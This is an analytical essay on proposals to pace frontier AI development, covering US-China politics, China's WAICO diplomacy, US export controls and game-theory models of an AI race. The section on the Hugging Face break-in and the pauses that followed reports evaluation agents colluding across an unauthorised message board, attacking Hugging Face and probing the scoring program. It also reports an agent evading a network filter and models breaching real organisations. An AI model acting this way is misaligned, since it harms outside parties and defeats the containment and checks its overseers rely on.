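In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The signers feared that AI systems would soon do much of AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, stresses that the letter asks for preparation and does not call for a slowdown now.

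The letter does not name China. It says only that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. This probably made the letter easier to sign, but it also left open what Washington might offer Beijing in return for joining.

As of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The signers' seniority is more significant, since they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Musk's company was notably absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter still understated the danger.

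Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said a slower pace would be needed "at some point in the future". Within days, Altman was talking about the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios summarized the industry's view as being that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

### Amodei's plan and its conditions for China

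On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

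He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He considers today's models worth studying, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

He wants both cooperation with China and a longer American lead. He wrote that pacing the whole world's progress would require working with China, but also that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants Washington to do meanwhile: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models from theft and act against unauthorised distillation.

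The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the essay's four levels of possible agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The level below a full pause is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

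He also wants a year or two, which is more time than his own rule allows without China. Under that rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, which is about seven months on Epoch's average. He therefore needs either a longer lead, which chip controls might provide, or China's agreement, which the controls make harder to get.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, focuses more on what America can do by itself. It called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing partly that authoritarian states must not build it first. It proposed American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei welcomed the planned incident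 channel with China but still wanted to keep restricting its access to chips.

Altman agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also gave the first essay general support. None of them commented specifically on the essay's demands about China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. Their endorsements don't show that American developers agree on what to ask of Beijing.

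### "Whoever wins SI"

Trump answered Amodei the next day. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes him as saying he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins". At the UN General Assembly later that month, he repeated the claim with his new name for the technology: "Whoever wins AI, whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligent wins." Republic World's *Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence* reports that in the same speech he rejected a "globalist scheme to control AI" and said America was ahead of China "by a lot". On 29 September he said there would be only a winner and a loser, and questioned whether anyone could come second, according to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets.

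Trump has not ruled out all regulation. In a CNBC interview in early July he said, "You need some guard rails, but you want to do as little as possible" (IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). On 13 September he again accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on new technology, but said "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating the risks (Yeni Safak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*). A day later he called the push to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said a strong, smart president was the only safeguard AI needed. He has consistently opposed anything that would slow American developers relative to China.

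His administration has nevertheless held up some of their products. Before the July letter, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune reports. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These decisions restricted who could use finished models and did not require either company to train more slowly, but they show that the administration will accept commercial costs when it sees a specific danger.

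The accord that six companies signed with the White House on 29 September also concerns safety controls more than speed. It provides for internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". Amodei says it calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but an auditor who inspects a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the laboratory every day.

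American public opinion may be closer to the letter's position than to Trump's. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. This is weak evidence of whether Americans would support an agreement with China, or what they would want if China carried on alone.

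### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei on 14 September. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for all parties to work together. Guo was objecting to the proposed curbs on China, and in the quoted remarks he neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace for everyone.

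The state-run Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from AI governance. It also argued that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control" over AI. Amodei fears loss of control too, and his plan does include talks with China. The newspaper's suspicion is still understandable, because he wants China to cooperate on safety while America limits the chips it can buy, and a Chinese official could reasonably take that as a request to stay behind.

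Chinese leaders also have fears about AI. The day before Guo spoke, a state journal published an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused hostile forces of using AI for propaganda against China. TVN24 reports that he presented Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cyber threats. If Beijing believes this, it has reason to want limits on American models, but also to build its own as fast as it can.

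The phrase Chinese leaders use most is "human control". Xi said in July that AI should always remain under human control. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu had told the UN Security Council the same in September 2025, and urged countries to prevent weapons that kill without human intervention, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. Ma also called for "non-discriminatory" conditions for developing technology and opposed protectionism, which amounts to an objection to export controls. Keeping AI under human control may eventually require developers to slow down, but no Chinese leader quoted here has said so.

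Two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Their signatures show that support for limits in China extends beyond diplomatic speeches, but neither man speaks for the government.

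### The argument that China will not stop

The usual argument against slowing down is that the United States cannot do it because China will not. That argument holds only if China would keep going, would overtake the United States as a result, and would do more harm by overtaking than both countries would do by moving too fast.

American technology companies have promoted this argument for years. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War" (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). The companies' claims deserve scrutiny because they gain from lighter regulation, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic would also gain from rules that slow its competitors and from keeping Chinese models out of its markets.

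It is hard to know whether China would keep going, because neither government has publicly proposed a limit to the other. Chinese policy gives some reason to think it might agree to one. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 concentrates on using AI across the economy, and aims for new AI devices and agents to reach over 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, and that talk of such a race could bring it about.

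The problem with this reply is that AI can become more capable whatever the government's aim. A model good enough to run a factory's software or do an engineer's work can also be good at hacking or AI research. Chinese companies also have goals beyond those in state plans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. And Kimi K3 reached its position on the benchmarks without Beijing setting a deadline for AGI.

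I think Ó hÉigeartaigh's point is more useful for judging the chances of an agreement than for predicting Chinese capabilities. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals could keep spreading existing models through its economy under a cap on frontier training. It would therefore give up less by accepting a cap than a government that expects superintelligence to decide who rules the world. This would change if Chinese leaders came to share Trump's view that second place is worth nothing.

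The premise that China would overtake the United States is weaker for a short slowdown than for a long one. mtslive, in *America First*, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore set the pace of progress alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues, like ChinaTalk, that an American slowdown would slow China too, and adds that it would leave less worth stealing. The project thinks Washington could impose such a policy on American companies with almost no preparation. These arguments suggest that the United States could slow down for a few months without being overtaken, especially given its advantage in compute. They apply much less to a two-year slowdown, which would give Chinese developers time to catch up.

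People also disagree about what China would gain by overtaking the US. Bessent has said that if China led in AI, "nothing else would matter", and Amodei argues that AI could let the Chinese Communist Party dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

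Those who fear a Chinese lead respond that if AI can speed up its own improvement, a lead of a few months might quickly become a very large one. But Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant. The prospect of such powerful AI makes losing the race look disastrous, but it also makes rushing to win more dangerous. That is a good reason to want an agreement, though it doesn't give either side a reason to trust the other to keep one.

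Even if the whole argument were right, it would apply only to measures that slow development substantially. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers rules requiring companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and tell the government what they find. It says the tests need some staff and compute but cost very little compared with a training run. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. That claim may be a reason to avoid a long pause, but it doesn't show that America should avoid safety rules this cheap.

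### The break-in behind the pauses

The incident that Amodei cites took place between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers. Some gave up their own chances so that the group could succeed.

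Amodei concedes that the economic damage was small, but he points to similar, less severe incidents at other companies. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The pauses that followed covered particular kinds of work. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For late September, the Press Trust of India and Reuters reported what OpenAI stopped:

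| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Safety concerns after the attack |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, reported on 31 August | Breaches during its own evaluations |
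| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models | From late September, with no end date | An agent that got past network controls on 20 September |
| OpenAI | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, reported on 28 September | Failure to stay within its authorised scope in tests |

OpenAI's report linked the late September pause to an agent in training that evaded a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

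These cases weaken the claim that no laboratory can slow down alone. Within three weeks of Axios reporting that view, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its most important training without waiting for Anthropic, Google or China. But it had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and the pause was short. A company that pauses briefly to avoid another break-in may still be unwilling to fall months behind a competitor.

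American companies continued to release models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers two days later. Reinforcement learning is only one stage of building a model, and a model released in September had already completed most of its training before the August pause.

Chinese developers kept releasing models too. Moonshot published K3 on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the pauses cannot explain K3's success. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and the revised DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in August, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was out by late September. Neither of the August models beat K3 on Epoch's index, so China's measured lag was growing again during the August pauses.

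These halts were too small to show whether America can pause without losing ground. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the frontier advances about half a point in two weeks, while the uncertainty in K3's score alone spans nearly five points. Even a complete two-week halt at every American laboratory would be too small to see in such data, and these covered only some work at two companies. Any effect on later models might not appear until 2027, when the new chip rental rules and better defences against distillation will also be affecting Chinese developers.

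The pauses are also very weak evidence of whether China would slow down in return. OpenAI and Anthropic acted to fix their own safety problems and asked nothing of Chinese companies. Beijing would have had to notice the August pause, decide it was genuine and persuade its developers to match it within a couple of weeks. A better test would be an American pause lasting several months, with a public offer to extend it if Chinese developers stopped comparable work and let someone verify that they had.

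## Whether adoption abroad gives China weight in negotiations

Developers in many countries use Chinese models, which could give Beijing influence over those countries' governments and, through them, over any agreement on AI. So far there is little sign that it has. China has brought 37 other countries into a new AI organisation, but the members with the highest known use of Chinese chatbots were already friendly to Beijing. The US government, rather than China's, cut foreigners off from AI in 2026, when it blocked their access to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June.

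### How use could become influence

Adoption abroad would give China weight in negotiations most directly if China could threaten to cut off customers who had no alternative. Open-weight models weaken this threat, because a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. Customers who use a Chinese developer's own cloud are more exposed, as is anyone counting on the next version. But many companies host DeepSeek's most popular model, so its users could switch hosts and keep the same model.

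Countries would depend more on China if it also exported the hardware. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* argues that China treats AI as "geopolitical infrastructure", like the Belt and Road, its programme of building ports, railways and power stations abroad. A country that bought a data centre full of Huawei chips might rely on the builder for years. But China currently has too few good chips to export many.

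Technical standards are a slower route to influence. If engineers abroad built their tools around Chinese formats and testing methods, those might become the international norm. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a July meeting where experts thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents. The use of Chinese models hasn't clearly settled whose standards will prevail yet, since developers can still switch easily to American models.

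China could also gain influence through its models' answers. But in CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking repeated the Party's talking points much less in Spanish and Arabic than in Chinese, and many people in the regions China is courting speak Spanish or Arabic. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to answer differently. Even if some users absorb Beijing's views, that is unlikely to change their government's position on AI.

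The remaining way adoption could give China weight is through goodwill, since a government that gets useful technology from China may support it in international forums. Beijing has worked hardest on this route, which also has the most evidence behind it.

### China's offers to other governments

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the annual AI conference in Shanghai. A Global AI Governance Action Plan came out at the same time. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* says the foreign ministry released it, while Just Security calls it a product of the conference. According to Just Security, the plan mattered mainly as a sign of where Chinese policy was heading, with China presenting itself as the champion of multilateral cooperation against American export controls.

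A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and will aim to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

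Arab 48 reported that the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Participants in the Brookings meeting called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They also said few African countries had taken part, which is hard to reconcile with ten of the 29 founders being African.

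Membership has since grown to 38. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to approve the agreement, in early November, and was still preparing to make the organisation fully operational. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, Vesti reported. China has also invited the EU to join, according to unnamed sources cited by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur and relayed by Zerkalo.

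WAICO's stated work includes sharing technology, coordinating national strategies, and running joint research and training, according to Klerk.ru. None of this commits members to a position on the pace of development. At the July 2026 conference, China's economic planning agency also presented an action plan covering eight areas, from computing to security, and a collection of examples of AI in use in more than 20 countries.

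Other countries have mostly received the models themselves. People at the Brookings meeting suggested that China had helped other countries build capacity more through open-weight releases than through diplomatic promises. Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai AI research institute and sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, similarly said that open-source AI lets developing countries adapt the technology to local needs (Xinhua).

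### The American answer

The US government wants to compete for the same customers through its American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer complete packages of chips, data, models, security and applications. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, at least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and no Chinese company may take part. Applicants must name a target market and the foreign competition there. Their case is stronger if buyers there are choosing between American and Chinese technology.

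Approved groups may get faster reviews of their export licences, access to federal credit and help from American diplomats. William Kimmitt, the trade official in charge, said in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) that America's continued leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the programme could endorse deals companies would have made anyway.

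The State Department runs a second effort, Pax Silica, to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June. Participants at the Brookings meeting questioned what it offers them, since it has no public roadmap and little money so far.

On both sides, announcements are well ahead of deliveries:

| Offer | What the government announced | What had happened by early December 2026 |
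|---|---|---|
| WAICO (China) | An organisation for AI cooperation and governance | 38 countries had signed, and at least China and Russia had approved the agreement |
| MAZU weather warnings (China) | Early-warning systems for other countries | Services in over 40 countries used it, according to Chinese state media |
| AI Exports Program (US) | Complete AI packages for foreign buyers | Commerce had chosen its first 33 packages and planned to take applications for specific deals from 30 November |
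| Qatar partnership (US) | Exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars | Commerce had agreed to allow the exports |
| Pax Silica (US) | Cooperation on supply chains | The State Department had invited bids for three projects worth $1–50 million each |

The figure of 33 packages comes from Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), and the Qatar deal from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). American companies already sell AI all over the world without the programme, so its slow start doesn't mean they are losing. But its rules show that the spread of Chinese technology has made Washington push harder for sales, which doesn't make it any more willing to slow AI development.

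### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no technical way to cut off only foreign nationals, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, so it shut out everyone, including the US National Security Agency.

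An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so most customers could use those instead.

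Three foreign politicians responded to the US embargo on Anthropic's latest models by arguing for alternatives or for capacity at home, but none recommended Chinese models in the remarks cited here. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology sovereignty, called the embargo "another wake-up call" (Kerry, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips (am.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026).

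Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that some customers would find Chinese models an attractive back-up for certain purposes, especially open models, which carry relatively little risk. He added that no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to worry the administration.

Evidence that anyone switched because of the order is weaker. Open-weight models gained share on Vercel's gateway between June and July. The suspension may have pushed companies towards models they could host themselves, but low prices were already attracting them. Chinese models had taken the lead on OpenRouter by early May, more than a month before the order. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects, but many of these must have been under way before June. Earlier in June, before the order, the EU launched a plan to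 depend less on foreign technology.

Some governments responded by moving closer to Washington. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands were among ten new partners that joined Pax Silica as a result of its summit on 25 and 26 June, while the order was still in force. Many signatories wanted the best models more than they feared losing them again, but they also wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American models.

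Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order made the export programme's strategy nonsensical. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will sell different versions of its models to different countries, keeping the strongest for itself and its closest allies. If that happens, a country offered a weaker version would have a good reason to keep a Chinese model running on its own machines.

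### The UN dialogue and the summit in India

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a week after the order ended. The UN had collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

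This suits China's message that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", as its ambassador, Jia Guide, told the UN Global Dialogue (Xinhua, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 2026). For a government short of computers and engineers, a free model is more attractive than a limit on how good models may become.

America has tried a similar message. Kerry writes that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy" at India's AI Impact Summit in February. That offer was harder to believe after June. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the government showed it could cut off access to American models at any time, without giving its reasons in advance.

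Neither meeting produced much that could decide negotiations between Washington and Beijing. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, as saying that agreement among all 193 member states was "almost impossible". The General Assembly has authorised only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Experts at the Brookings meeting doubted that the UN would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

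China can still attract many countries to its events at the UN. According to a Chinese state media report carried by 24 Chasa, more than 70 countries and international organisations attended China's UN briefing on the Shanghai conference on 31 July, and those present expressed support for WAICO. But expressing support for a new organisation doesn't commit a country to anything.

### Whether heavy users side with China

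Heavy use and political support appear to go together. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market outside China in 2025 was highest in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, which all became founding members of WAICO. Pakistan, which has its own version of China's weather system, also signed. No G7 or EU country joined.

Politics most likely explains the use of DeepSeek in Russia, Belarus and Cuba. All three had poor relations with Washington and good ones with Beijing long before DeepSeek existed. The absence of ChatGPT and Claude from these countries also helped DeepSeek.

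The pattern does not hold elsewhere. DeepSeek is unusually popular in Africa, but more than 40 of the continent's 54 countries were not among the first signatories. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. American companies use Chinese models heavily on OpenRouter, but this has not made the US government friendlier to China.

A proper test would compare countries that started with similar relations with China but then adopted its models to different degrees. Microsoft's figures for a few countries are too sparse for this comparison, and they cover only one chatbot. On present evidence, a government's existing alliances predict its position much better than its citizens' choice of model does.

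### Why a two-country agreement needs other countries

Third countries could weaken a pacing agreement even if their adoption of Chinese models gives China little influence over them, because they host data centres, hold copies of the model weights, and can refuse to join.

Hosting matters most in the short run. If an agreement capped only the computing inside the United States and China, companies from either country could train their next models in a third country. At the $37,500 that an H200 chip cost in China a year ago, even $10 billion would buy Qatar about 270,000, which is 27 times the number used in the five-week training run described earlier. The newer chips Qatar is likely to want cost more, but each also does more computing. American companies are also investing in data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway.

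The two governments could deal with this by limiting their own companies wherever they operate. The US already has some of the tools, since it decides who gets its chips. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November rule will bring much more scrutiny to chip sales to data centres owned by third parties abroad. Washington has far more leverage over host countries here than Beijing does, because those countries want Nvidia's chips more than they need Chinese model weights, which they can download anyway.

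Copies of model weights are harder to deal with, because people in any country could keep adapting them after a limit on new training runs took effect. Whether anyone could detect this is a separate, technical problem.

A country that refused to join an agreement could, in principle, train its own frontier model. Few have the chips to try, and if Leicht is right about the American lead in chips and data centres, none is likely to overtake the United States soon. The risk would grow the longer the agreement lasted, as chips and methods improved and more countries could afford a large training run.

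China's diplomacy might eventually give it something useful to offer Washington, if Beijing could persuade WAICO's members to accept an agreement. Beijing could also encourage them to oppose limits on open-weight models, using the argument about free choice that Jia made in Geneva. It has not publicly done either in connection with a pacing agreement.

### What officials say and what analysts infer

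The idea that adoption abroad strengthens China's bargaining position comes mainly from analysts. The wording on AI that the two governments published after their September summit covers risks, benefits and incidents, but not whose models other countries use. American officials talk about adoption when promoting exports, as Kimmitt did, and Chinese officials do so when addressing developing countries. Neither is evidence that anyone has used it as an argument in negotiations.

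The Business Times argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. CEPA, an American think tank, said after the June order that Chinese systems are entirely beyond the reach of American export controls and would probably match Fable 5 within months. These are reasonable predictions about markets and norms, but they don't explain how Beijing would use a Brazilian company's adoption of Qwen to get a concession from Washington.

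Beijing controls whether Chinese developers publish the weights of their next models, and Washington might want it to hold back the most dangerous ones. Beijing could promise to do so in return for chips or lower tariffs. But that bargaining power comes from what the models can do, not from how widely they are used. Washington would worry about a freely available model that was good at hacking even if hardly anyone had downloaded it.

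### Blame as a reason to want rules

Wide use may even be a burden for Chinese companies. The more people run their models, the more likely it is that one will be involved in a serious crime or accident, and a developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy or see what it did. Bessent blamed a Chinese model for the attacks on French supermarket refrigerators but offered no public evidence. Chinese developers could lose foreign customers over accusations like this, even when the accusations are wrong.

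That gives Beijing a reason to want agreed ways to establish which model was involved in an incident and who was responsible. Participants at the Brookings meeting listed the response to incidents with open-weight models among the specific matters on which the two countries could cooperate. Beijing's move towards security reviews before the release of frontier weights also suggests such an interest, although it may care more about keeping its best technology at home.

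Rules of this kind would still fall far short of a pacing agreement. A Chinese developer worried about its reputation could want stronger safeguards, a fair investigation after an accident and a clear limit on its liability, and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

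## What formal models say about slowing down with a short lead

A country can fear an AI disaster and still refuse to slow down first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that refusal makes sense. Its models show which beliefs would make a pacing agreement hold and how much the size of the American lead matters, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

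### Two games with the same choices

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence or continue. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out the payoffs from the value of winning, the harm of a disaster and the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. It assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, that two countries which both continue have equal chances, and that nothing changes if both pause. If winning is worth 10 and a disaster −90, a country's expected payoffs are:

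| This country | The other country | Payoff at 5% risk of disaster | Payoff at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Continues | Pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Pauses | Continues | −14 | −26 |
| Continues | Continues | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5% risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get −4.5, although both would have preferred the 0 from pausing together. At 20% risk, it becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to pause if the other pauses but to continue if the other continues. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

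The game changes when the probability of disaster exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the harm. Here that threshold is 10%. It would be 50% if a disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if a disaster were 99 times as bad.

The harm from losing the race does not appear in this formula, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise how confident each country must be that the other will pause. With the payoffs in the table and a 20% risk, a country should pause if it thinks the other is more than 44% likely to pause. If losing were twice as bad as winning is good, that threshold would rise to 55%. With the original payoffs and a 12% risk, just above the level at which the game becomes a stag hunt, the threshold would be 81%. An agreement can therefore fail in a stag hunt simply because neither country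 is confident enough that the other will pause.

The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He concluded that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race. In this model, his argument mainly supports demanding strong verification, unless he also thinks the risk of disaster is low.

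*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also derives a prisoner's dilemma, but in a different way. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both countries, and this omission largely determines the result. The paper justifies it on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a later one.

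Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the same fear of a decisive military advantage but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence is that powerful, racing towards it raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control, and that states that put survival first face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, an effect that a game with one simultaneous choice cannot represent.

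### Why a close rival can make the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

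When everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ, and the enmity between the teams, e. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would then be its chance of a good result. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that much safety, up to a maximum of 1, before the second team gains by taking bigger risks to overtake it. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the lead raises that chance to 80%, and halving the enmity instead lowers it to 20%.

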